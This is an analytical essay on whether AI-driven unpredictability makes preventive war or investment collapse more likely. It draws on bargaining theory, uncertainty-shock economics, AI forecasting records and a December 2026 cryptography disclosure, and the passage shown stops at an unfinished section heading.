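# Does AI-Driven Unpredictability Raise the Risk of Preemptive War and Investment Collapse?

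## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Artificial intelligence (AI) could make war or economic crisis more likely in several ways, including through new weapons and job losses. One argument is that rapid deployment of AI makes states and markets worse at forecasting one another, and that this unpredictability does harm whatever AI turns out to be able to do. A government that cannot tell how strong its rival will be in two years becomes more willing to strike first. Investors who cannot tell which businesses will survive delay spending, stockpile what they may later be unable to buy, and move their money somewhere safer.

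Both parts of the claim appear in recent writing. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, reports interviews with senior national security figures, none of whom felt confident predicting how AI will affect relations between states. It argues that uncertainty about whether an opponent is about to gain an advantage makes preventive war attractive. The journalist Derek Thompson describes a science-fiction story about AI that moved a trillion dollars in the market, and he applies a screenwriter's line about Hollywood, "nobody knows anything", to the whole debate over AI's future. Neither account settles whether unpredictability is the cause. Investors who sell after reading a frightening story may feel less sure about future profits, or they may simply expect lower ones.

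The claim mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These models write software, solve hard mathematics problems and work as agents, taking many steps on their own towards a goal that a person has set. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Chinese developers are some months behind. The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so a foreign government could test every system on the market and still not know how good the best one is. Much of the strategic debate looks ahead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks.

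### The chain of links

The argument is that AI deployment makes governments and firms worse at predicting each other, that this changes their incentives, and that the changed incentives lead to war or investment collapse. Any of these three steps could be false even if the other two are true. Investment collapse means a large, fast and broad fall in business investment, not just a fall in share prices.

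AI might improve foresight. Pruet and colleagues note that AI systems already forecast world events about as accurately as experts, and they raise the possibility that AI will shorten the time for which a state can keep a secret. If states had fewer secrets, their actions might be easier to predict.

Even if forecasts do get worse, the incentives to strike first or delay investment could grow or shrink. A government that has no idea what an attack would set off has a reason not to launch one. The OpenAI paper treats a state's belief that it has time to respond to an AI-based disruption as stabilising, which suggests that the time left to act may matter more than the inability to predict. Incentives also don't determine outcomes. A government tempted to strike can still accept a deal, and a firm that postpones a factory may build it a few months later.

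AI could also cause a crisis without any loss of foresight. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses a game-theoretic model in which AI makes crises faster and more severe through superior information processing, reliance on common data, speed, and the gain each trader gets from doing what the others do. Such a crash would be AI-driven, but it would be weak evidence that unpredictability is dangerous, because better information processing would be part of the cause.

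### Spread and average

In this claim, unpredictability means a wider spread of outcomes that observers think possible. People often confuse this with a worse expected outcome when they talk loosely about uncertainty. Researchers can't observe unpredictability directly, so they infer it from the size of forecast errors, disagreement among forecasters, or how far ahead forecasts stay useful.

A narrow bet on a coin toss pays $90 on heads and $110 on tails. A wide bet pays nothing on heads and $200 on tails. Both pay $100 on average. A poor bet pays $60 or $80, so it has the same spread as the narrow bet but an average $30 lower. Someone who has to swap the narrow bet for the wide one faces more uncertainty, while having to swap it for the poor one is bad news but adds no uncertainty.

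In *Increasing Risk* (1970), the economists Rothschild and Stiglitz defined this idea precisely. They proved that three descriptions of a wider bet are equivalent: it equals the narrower bet plus noise that averages out to zero; it has the same average but more weight in the tails; and everyone who dislikes risk prefers the narrower bet. Variance, the usual statistical measure of spread, does not always rank bets the same way.

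Uncertainty often leads investors to hold back, because they can usually keep their money in cash, which has a fairly narrow range of outcomes. A state considering an attack has no similarly safe option. War has about as wide a range of possible outcomes as any choice a government can make, so risk aversion alone is a reason not to strike. The claim that AI-driven unpredictability raises the risk of preemptive war therefore needs a reason other than risk aversion.

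Vulnerability is one possible reason a wider spread of outcomes is dangerous. If the bettor owes $80 in rent tonight, the narrow bet always covers it, while the wide bet fails half the time despite having the same average. The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, makes a similar point about states. Those that a surprise attack cannot destroy have time and room for error, so they need not act on the first ambiguous sign of a threat. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor had made its intentions clear because the sea protected it, but Austria could not because it had strong powers on every side. On this view, a wider spread is dangerous to states that have little room to absorb a bad result.

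But a bettor who owes $120 has no use for the narrow bet and will take the wide one. A state that expects to lose everything by waiting is in the same position. It gambles because it expects to do badly, and the spread of outcomes only makes the gamble possible.

In practice, spread and average rarely change separately. *Fluctuations in Uncertainty* (Bloom, 2013), a review of the economic research, describes 17 sudden rises in uncertainty between 1962 and 2008, which Bloom had identified from jumps in stock-market volatility. The events behind them include the Cuban Missile Crisis, the assassination of President Kennedy and the attacks of 11 September 2001. All but one of the events also lowered expected growth, and the exception was a minor one, a turn in the business cycle in October 1982. Anyone who blames uncertainty for the slump after such an event has to show that the bad news alone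 would not have been enough to cause it.

### What nobody knows and what one side hides

Several nuclear powers keep part of their arsenal on submarines because submarines are hard to find. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, so that a century of military science arrives in a decade. If two rivals are equally unsure whether this will happen, they have shared uncertainty. If one of them has secretly built a working sensor, it has private information, meaning knowledge about its own strength or aims that the other side lacks.

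Rivals can bargain over something neither of them knows. Two heirs can agree to split the contents of a locked box without opening it. Once one of them has looked inside, the other has reason to distrust any offer. But the heir who looked could just tell the truth, so secrecy alone does not quite explain a failed deal. Powell (2006) says an informational problem requires both private information and incentives to misrepresent it. The state with the submarine sensor meets both conditions, since it has reason to hide a sensor that is most useful while the other side's boats keep sailing as before.

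AI may well add to both kinds of ignorance. The essay *Don't Bet the Future* argues that automating AI research speeds up progress while making its direction harder for everyone to foresee. It also stresses how little states know about what their competitors know, and gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a hacking operation that became public in 2023 after years inside critical American infrastructure. The same passage adds, though, that secrecy within a government keeps its analysts from learning everything their own side knows, so a state can hold private information that its advisers lack.

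In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) used "risk" for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes, either by calculation, as with a coin, or from past records, as with house fires. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which they do not, generally because the situation is too unusual to group with others. A contest over AGI looks like uncertainty in this sense, because there are no earlier contests from which to estimate a frequency. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

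It is less clear how much the distinction changes what people do. Knight thought that a person facing a one-off decision turns an opinion into rough odds and acts on them as if they had been measured. But unknown odds make it much harder to pool risks. An insurer that covers ten thousand houses can be nearly sure of the total bill, but nobody can do that with great-power crises. When the odds are unknown, there is also no record that could settle an argument, so two governments with the same evidence and no secrets from each other may still disagree about who would win a war. Bloom, like many economists, uses "uncertainty" for both measurable and unknown odds.

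### Preemptive attack and preventive war

A preemptive attack is one that a state launches because it believes its enemy is about to attack. The textbook example is Israel's strike in June 1967 against Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai desert, though scholars still dispute how well it fits. A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 followed this logic, since Israel feared a future Iraqi bomb rather than an imminent attack.

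Public debate often confuses preemptive war with preventive war. *Preemptive strikes overview*, an EBSCO reference entry, calls the Osirak raid preemptive. The political scientist Stacie Goddard, as reported by Noon Post, observes that Israeli leaders routinely call strikes preemptive when they look more like preventive war. The term presumably appeals partly because it sounds like self-defence. Writers on AI also use it for what is mostly prevention. In Pruet and colleagues' scenario, a state that is permanently behind in AI may "preemptively" hobble its rival's programme. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay, warns of "pre-emptive war" before one state builds superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability.

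A government considering preemption has to guess what its rival's forces will do in the next hours or days, while one considering prevention has to guess how strong its rival will be in some years' time and how it will then behave. AI could make either forecast harder without affecting the other.

Preventive war does not require unpredictability. Suppose a state foresees with full confidence that a power shift (an expected change in the relative strength of two states) will give its rival a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that others can no longer resist or retaliate. The state may attack because it can predict the shift so well. Better prediction would reduce this motive only if it showed a less threatening future.

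### Theories of war and of investment

Political scientists have two well-developed accounts of how states that would prefer peace can end up fighting. One is the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe and lead them to respond. Jervis introduces it with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing, so each will stay only if sure of the others. Jervis also cites a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did, and found that building was on balance the better choice.

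Unpredictability matters in this account because it can weaken the hunters' trust in one another. Scholars disagree, however, about how much worse it can make things. Jervis holds that the security dilemma can be severe or mild, depending partly on how vulnerable states are. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, finds that great powers always face it and almost always compete. If that is right, AI adds uncertainty to a rivalry that would exist anyway, and the added danger is harder to establish.

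The other account treats war as a failure of bargaining. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) argues that under very broad conditions there is a settlement both sides would prefer to a risky and costly fight, and that only two mechanisms explain why rational leaders fail to reach it. One is private information combined with an incentive to misrepresent it. The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it, for instance once it has grown stronger. Shared uncertainty is not one of these mechanisms, which is the most serious theoretical difficulty for the war half of the claim. Unpredictability would have to work through private information, commitment problems, or leaders who do not reason as the theory assumes.

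Some of the dangers that writers attribute to a confusing, fast-moving period are commitment problems. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on what may happen once AI automates scientific research, warns that new technology could make it impossible for a state to retaliate after a nuclear attack. There might then be no peace that every side had an interest in keeping. This danger comes from a change in what weapons can do, and it would be just as great if everyone saw the change coming.

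The investment half of the claim draws on the economics of uncertainty shocks, which are sudden rises in uncertainty considered apart from any change in the expected outcome. Bloom describes three ways such a shock reduces spending. Firms delay hiring and building because they value the option to wait, which lets them learn more before making an irreversible decision. Lenders and shareholders demand a higher risk premium, or extra return for bearing risk, so finance costs more. Households save more as a precaution. Bloom estimates that the jump in uncertainty in 2008 accounted for perhaps a third of that recession's fall in output.

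The claim about AI adds two more drastic responses, capital flight and hoarding. In capital flight, investors rapidly move money out of a country or type of asset into places they think are safer. Hoarding means buying and holding more of a good than current use requires, for fear that it will later run short or be withheld.

In the same theory, uncertainty can also increase investment. A wider spread of outcomes includes bigger successes, so a firm that can drop a failed project cheaply may invest more, which could explain some evidence that uncertainty encourages research and development. Firms can also expand in good conditions and shrink in bad ones, so a wider spread of conditions may raise average output. Bloom suggests that good news rarely causes uncertainty shocks because it comes too gradually, as the internet did. AI could instead raise investors' expected returns and widen the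 range of outcomes they think possible within the same few months, in which case the higher expected returns may outweigh the reasons to wait.

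## Whether AI makes states and markets harder to forecast

If AI makes governments and firms worse at predicting one another, their forecasts should be getting worse in ways outsiders can check. The usual signs of unpredictability are larger errors, more disagreement and a shorter period over which forecasts are useful. Forecasts can worsen on one of these measures while improving on another.

### Measuring predictability

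Forecast error is the gap between what a forecaster expected and what happened. For yes-or-no questions, researchers often measure it with the Brier score, which squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. If four out of five such events happen, the forecaster's average score is 0.16, which is 0.09 better than the 0.25 from answering 50% to every question. That margin should shrink if the world becomes less predictable.

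Forecasters can keep a good record even as the world becomes harder to predict. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, though they showed systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Forecasters are well calibrated when the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. If events become harder to predict, a good forecaster can stay perfectly calibrated by moving every answer closer to 50%. The study is therefore good evidence about forecasters' calibration, but it doesn't show whether the world is getting easier or harder to predict.

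Disagreement is easier to observe because nobody has to wait for the outcome, but it is not new. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck in the 1980s by fundamental disagreements among respected analysts about how the cold war was going. Disagreement among experts about great-power rivalry today may therefore be normal. Disagreement can also be low just before a surprise, if everyone shares the same wrong assumption.

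The useful range of a forecast is the time over which it beats a naive guess, such as "next year will be like this year" or "the recent trend will continue". Weather forecasts beat the seasonal average for perhaps ten days. Defence planners need a range of decades, because ships and missiles take years to build and serve for a generation. NATO's Science and Technology Organization estimates how long advances in different fields will take. Pruet and colleagues note that AI could upset those estimates, and that the technical uncertainty is too large to quantify the effect. If so, military planners cannot forecast as far ahead as they used to, even though no particular forecast has failed yet.

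### The record on AI progress and on growth

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks eleven prominent public predictions about AI and had settled five of them by September 2026. The prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The other four expected too much too soon: that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents in 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, and five is a tiny sample, so the 20% hit rate isn't a fair measure of careful forecasters.

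Robert de Neufville, a careful forecaster, instead underestimated language models. In 2025 he wrote that the best models still could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and he suspected that they might be unsuited to the task. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judged them close to human performance. By then AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest.

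People who simply extended trend lines did better. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they had long predicted AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. But the forecast depends on which line one extends. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of forecasting bots with a team of professionals on the forecasting platform Metaculus, where a score of zero means a tie. The bots scored -11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, then -8.9, then -17.7, and -20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Anyone who extended that series in mid-2025 would have predicted a widening gap, but the bots scored -1.25 in spring 2026 and -0.26 in summer 2026.

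Economic growth has been less surprising so far. Axios reported in November 2026 that the US economy had grown at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, after an upward revision that partly reflected business investment in AI. That is fast, but the US has had many quarters like it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% from a year earlier, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years.

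Opinions about future growth differ much more. Pruet and colleagues cite a model by the research group Epoch AI in which AI doubles the world's productivity in three years, if AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. That is growth of about 26% a year. At 2.1% a year, doubling takes about 33 years. So growth looks predictable from its recent record but very unpredictable from the range of scenarios that serious people defend. An investor who has to value a company's profits in the 2030s will care more about that range.

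### Capabilities that outsiders cannot see

The argument that states are becoming harder to predict rests largely on the difficulty of observing each other's AI capabilities. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but images of a data centre don't show how capable the model inside is.

Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Outsiders may not see everything a public model can do, either. When OpenAI announced its Astra model in September, it planned to limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026).

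The owner of a model may not know its limits either. Pruet and colleagues point out that many tasks a model cannot do with little reasoning become possible once it has enough computing power to reason at length. A laboratory that tests with little computing power can therefore underestimate its own system. This part of the uncertainty is shared, at least until someone runs the longer test and holds the result as private information.

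Pruet and colleagues list twelve technical questions that they think matter most for relations between states:

- On the use of force, they ask when AI will speed up militarily significant science, how far it will lower the resources needed for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and what would let it surpass people at strategy and negotiation.
- On national resources, they ask whether computing power will become decisive, how much a country's economic growth and military advantage will depend on the computing it has for running models, how much computing and research it takes to reach important thresholds, and how costs will change.
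- On what states know of each other, they ask how robust secrecy is, how well AI can draw useful conclusions from many sources, how far it will shorten decisions, whether major discoveries could happen in a data centre with little outward sign, and how well AI will forecast and shape behaviour.

The list shows how much is unsettled, but it can't show that predictability has fallen. A similar list from the late 1940s might have been just as long, and the authors themselves compare the present with the early Cold War.

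In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, the technologist Eric Drexler gives a reason to expect more surprises. When experiments are slow and expensive, researchers mostly refine designs that they know will work, and progress comes in modest steps. As AI takes over designing, coding and testing, experiments take less time and money, so unfamiliar designs become worth trying. Most of these will presumably fail, but a few may produce a sudden leap. New algorithms can also reduce the computing that a given result requires, which makes forecasts based on counting chips unreliable.

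Drexler is more confident about the long run. Some capabilities depend on others, so their order should hold even if their dates change. For example, provably secure software comes early because trustworthy systems for mutual inspection need it, while the mass deployment of verifiably defensive weapons comes later because it needs large productive capacity. Knowing this order is useful for planning a distant settlement between rivals, but it gives little help to a government that wants to know whether its opponent will have a dangerous new capability next spring.

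### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

A recent surprise shows how this can happen. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The agency said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that weakened some systems now in use, but nobody named the systems. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call in a late-night joint statement. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects the statement and other reactions.

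On its own, the NSA described a significant threat, but a joint notice from the NSA and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread one. The Rupture Brief notes in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but saw no immediate threat. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the British agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

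Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. The companies did not identify the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They consulted the US government on what to disclose and when.

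An outsider might try to judge the danger from what the insiders do. Both companies brought forward their own switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, while Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems. The gap may exist only because a whole country is harder to switch than a company, but an outsider can't check this without access to the secret.

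The discovery was only partly foreseeable. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues included threats to encryption in a set of possible disruptions, drawn from fields where they thought at least some progress was likely within the next few decades. In July, Anthropic described AI-assisted attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Neither attack affected any system in operation. A careful reader would have expected more such results, but hardly a discovery about cryptography in daily use before the end of the year. In its December blog post *Cryptographic agility* (2026), the British agency describes the field as developing "more quickly than we are used to".

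The announcement also left states with unequal knowledge of the flaws. Before anyone had found them, every state was equally ignorant. Now two companies and the US government know what the flaws are, Britain knows at least that they are real, and other governments know only that there is something to find. The companies warned that American laboratories are not the only ones, so a foreign laboratory might have found the same flaws and kept quiet. Secret knowledge of this sort predates AI. Britain's signals intelligence agency discovered public-key cryptography, the basis of much internet security, and kept it secret for years before others published the idea.

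Bitcoin uses elliptic-curve cryptography to prove that an owner has authorised a payment. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing, and on the evening of 2 December he told people to assume that the problem affected everything that uses elliptic curves or RSA, another common system. Bitcoin then fell by as much as 14%, from about $59,300 to near $50,900 (Torpey, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*). On Friday evening it lost about another 10% in half an hour. By Saturday morning the whole cryptocurrency market had lost $203 billion in 24 hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*).

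Much of the fall in bitcoin's price could come from a lower expected value rather than from uncertainty itself. Suppose holders had valued a bitcoin at $60,000 and now saw a one-in-five chance that the flaw would make it worthless. Its expected value would drop to $48,000 even if no one demanded a higher return for the added risk. Standard Chartered did lower its forecasts, cutting its year-end target for bitcoin from $100,000 to $60,000, according to the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 in *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026). The bank also halved its 2027 forecast to $100,000, in part because bitcoin has no central authority to organise an upgrade, as Inquisitr reports in *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

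Debt made the fall worse because cryptocurrency investors borrow heavily, and lenders force them to sell when prices drop. More than 500,000 traders faced forced sales by early Saturday. Roughly half of the month's loss came before the NSA's notice. Inquisitr puts Saturday's low, just under $41,000, at about half the price on 4 November, which implies that the price was then above $80,000. Berkowitz shows that it had already fallen to about $61,200 by 1 December.

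The lack of information probably still mattered. *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* (Sabin, 2026) describes how executives and influencers responded to it with alarming interpretations. In a post he later deleted, Prince suggested that the findings were worse than a break of RSA-2048, a widely used form of RSA. The investor Martin Shkreli claimed that OpenAI had found a way for ordinary computers to match quantum ones on the relevant problems, which OpenAI researchers denied. For a few days investors had to take seriously far more possibilities than the companies ever confirmed. The joint statement lifted bitcoin to around $44,600, but the price had lost those gains by mid-afternoon. This is weak evidence about the effect of calmer information, because the companies still hadn't told investors whether the flaws affected elliptic curves.

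Sabin compares the episode to an October scare over flaws in the programming language PHP that proved much harder to exploit than early warnings suggested. After enough false alarms, people may ignore a warning that deserves attention. Public warnings would then become less useful for forecasting, even if the officials issuing them were as well informed as before.

### Better forecasters and steadier trends

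AI is also improving forecasting tools. In Wilson's summer 2026 comparison, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). A year earlier the gap had been 20 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots scored -12.08, so a government or firm that picked its bots carelessly would have done much worse.

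AI that only matches professional forecasters makes forecasts of their quality much easier to get, but doesn't reduce the errors that even the best forecasters make. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that a team of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A small ministry or company that could never afford such a team may now forecast about as well as a large one.

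Some AI forecasters may already be doing better than markets. Alexander met one founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on future events, and another who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them but says the stock-market result could be luck. Traders who foresee events better than the market make prices more accurate when they trade. Until prices adjust, other traders are dealing with someone who knows more, and they may become more reluctant to trade.

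Progress within laboratories can be steady too. In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind's internal index of AI capability had risen at a constant rate. The company saw no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. If his statement reflects a change at the lab, progress may not stay steady.

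Drexler's cheap experiments could make total progress smoother. If a laboratory runs 10 experiments, each with a 1% chance of a useful gain, it will probably get no successes and occasionally get one. If it runs 10,000 independent experiments, it can expect about 100 successes, usually within 20 either way. This works only if the gains are of similar size. If one experiment in 10,000 matters more than all the others combined, running more experiments makes the leap happen sooner but doesn't make progress smoother. An index that combines many skills can also rise smoothly while one skill, such as finding flaws in encryption, jumps.

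Computing power also follows a regular trend. Pruet and colleagues note that the largest models available today used more than ten billion times as much computing as the largest of 2010. They add that analysts can approximate further growth because technology and cost limit it. They suggest that countries track how fast a nation can run models of a given quality. This would give a rival's analysts a rough sense of scale, though as the Epoch AI example shows, nobody knows how much computing it takes to reach the important thresholds.

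AI may also expose secrets. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what a cabinet discussed about a war plan, from technological secrets, such as how a weapon works. An AI that infers behaviour from public traces might approximate what was said in a closed meeting without a spy, and one that is good at science might rediscover a weapon's design without stealing it. The same technology could hide new secrets, since an advance inside a small data centre may be nearly impossible to see from outside. They think AI could expose existing secrets and hide new ones at the same time.

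### Predicting a rival who hides and adapts

Forecasting tournaments offer favourable conditions for prediction. Their questions have clear answers, much of the evidence is public, and the forecasts don't affect the events. Alexander notes that researchers don't yet know how AI's skill declines on other kinds of question, such as conditional forecasts (for example, how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash).

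Governments often ask conditional questions. A minister considering a ban on chip exports wants to know what the rival will do if the ban goes ahead and what it will do otherwise. Only one of these forecasts can ever be scored, because the government will either impose the ban or not. An adviser who warns against a ban may therefore never find out whether the warning was right, whereas forecasters on Metaculus can learn from hundreds of settled questions.

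The rival may also change its behaviour when it learns that someone can predict it. Suppose a convoy has two routes and takes the northern one on 80% of its trips. An enemy that always waits in the north will find it 80% of the time. If the convoy's commander discovers this and starts choosing the route by coin toss, even the best forecaster will be right only half the time. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, fears that enemies with AI will find American forces "because we have patterns in the way we do operations". Forces that take this warning seriously will make their operations less regular.

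Only some behaviour can change this way. A state can randomise a patrol route but not the construction of a power station that takes five years to build, and it cannot easily hide the mobilisation of an army. Forecasting is probably most useful for predicting slow, expensive preparations and least useful for predicting choices a commander can make at the last moment.

If both sides have AI, their advantages may not cancel out. Pruet and colleagues describe traps that look attractive until a planner thinks enough steps ahead. A side whose AI can plan twelve moves ahead may lay a trap that an opponent who can plan only eight will walk into. The first side then predicts its rival well, while the rival is surprised. An opponent can also plant false evidence for the forecaster to find, which is rarely a problem in public forecasting tournaments.

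### States and markets

States' near-term capabilities have plausibly become harder to forecast. Important discoveries can now happen in private, on models that foreigners cannot test, and a few people can then decide who hears about them. The evidence is mostly reasoning and examples, because governments don't publish their forecasts of each other and nobody can compare this year's errors with those of the 1980s. The evidence also covers only capabilities, and AI may even make intentions easier to read. Because much of the new difficulty comes from private information, the claim about preemptive war depends more on one side knowing things the other doesn't than on general uncertainty.

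Ordinary economic outcomes show little sign of having become harder to predict, and cheap, competent forecasters should help investors with many of them. The difficulty is mostly with assets whose value depends on a technical assumption that AI might overturn, such as that a code is secure or that a software company is ahead of its competitors. These assets can lose much of their value in a few days, and investors can't tell from the price alone how much of the loss comes from uncertainty and how much from bad news.

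## War from private information about strength

War destroys lives and property, so both sides would do better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement it would produce. Fearon's bargaining model in *Rationalist explanations for war* shows how one side's private knowledge can prevent that agreement.

### The offer that risks war

Two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a territory that they can divide at any point. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and both sides suffer losses from the fighting. Suppose the two are evenly matched and these losses are worth 0.1 to each. Each then expects 0.4 from fighting, so both would rather accept any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 than fight. If A were stronger, the range of acceptable splits would shift in A's favour, but it would still be 0.2 wide, because its width equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

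The result assumes that the states can divide the prize. Fearon doesn't think this assumption excludes many disputes, because governments can add payments, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska, or link one issue to another. They could also use lotteries, as Mafia families have done to share out construction contracts.

Now suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.5 + d or 0.5 − d, and only B knows which. A makes one offer, which B can accept or reject by going to war. A strong B expects 0.4 + d from fighting, and a weak B expects 0.4 − d.

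A has two sensible offers. The safe one gives B 0.4 + d, which B accepts whether it is strong or weak, and leaves A with 0.6 − d. The low one gives B only 0.4 − d. A weak B accepts it and A keeps 0.6 + d, but a strong B fights, and A can then expect 0.4 − d. The low offer is worth 0.5 to A on average, whatever d is. Once d exceeds 0.1, A does better with the low offer, and war follows half the time. A is acting rationally when it accepts this even chance of war in return for better terms if B turns out to be weak.

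If B doesn't know its own strength either, it expects 0.4 from war however large d is. A offers 0.4 and B accepts, even if d is 0.4 and B's chance of winning could be either 90% or 10%. There is also no war if both sides know B's strength, because A then offers exactly what B could get by fighting. The war is caused by B knowing something that A doesn't, not by the range of possible strengths, which is the same in all these cases.

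The threshold of 0.1 is half the two sides' combined costs. If war costs each side 0.2, the threshold doubles to 0.2.

| Cost of war to each side | d | Value to A of the safe offer | Value to A of the low offer | Chance of war if only B knows | Chance of war if neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0% | 0% |
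| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 50% | 0% |

These costs are measured as a share of the prize's value. If the prize becomes three times as valuable and war stays equally destructive, a cost of 0.3 falls to 0.1, and so does the threshold. AI could therefore make this kind of war more likely by raising the stakes, even if what each side knows stays the same.

A's choice also depends on how likely it thinks B is to be strong. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, give a general formula for this choice, which they call the risk-return trade-off. With costs of 0.1 each and d at 0.2, A makes the low offer unless it thinks the chance that B is strong is above two-thirds. With d at 0.05, that threshold falls to one-third.

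So far the example has treated an even chance of the whole prize as equal in value to a certain half. Most leaders would presumably take the half. Fearon shows that such risk aversion widens the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, and that some deals would exist even if fighting cost nothing. Risk aversion also makes the low offer less tempting. Suppose both sides value a share at its square root, so that half the prize is worth about 0.71 as much as the whole. With costs of 0.1 each, d must then reach about 0.49, close to its maximum of 0.5, before A gambles on the low offer. Cautious leaders may therefore keep the peace despite large secrets about strength. The exception is a leader who likes to gamble with the survival of the state, and Fearon suggests Hitler as a possible case.

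### Why B can't simply tell A

A learns nothing by asking B how strong it is, because a weak B would claim to be strong to get the better offer. Fearon proves that if B loses nothing by making an announcement, the announcement doesn't change the risk of war, as long as A doesn't choose its demand at random.

In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

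A state can make its claims more believable through actions such as mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputation at home, but only if a weaker or less determined state would be unwilling to do the same. Actions that carry a real risk of war meet this condition well, so an attempt to clear up a misunderstanding can itself start a war.

States also hide strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved over the previous decade. Japan repeatedly offered to compromise, but Russia refused to make real concessions to a state it thought would not dare attack.

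Japan could not solve the problem by telling the Russians how good its forces were, because they had no reason to believe it. Detailed evidence might have persuaded them, but it would also have helped them prepare. Fearon acknowledged in 1995 that nobody had fully worked out the theory of how concealment leads to disagreements about strength, which is the part of the theory most relevant to AI.

### Can both sides expect to win?

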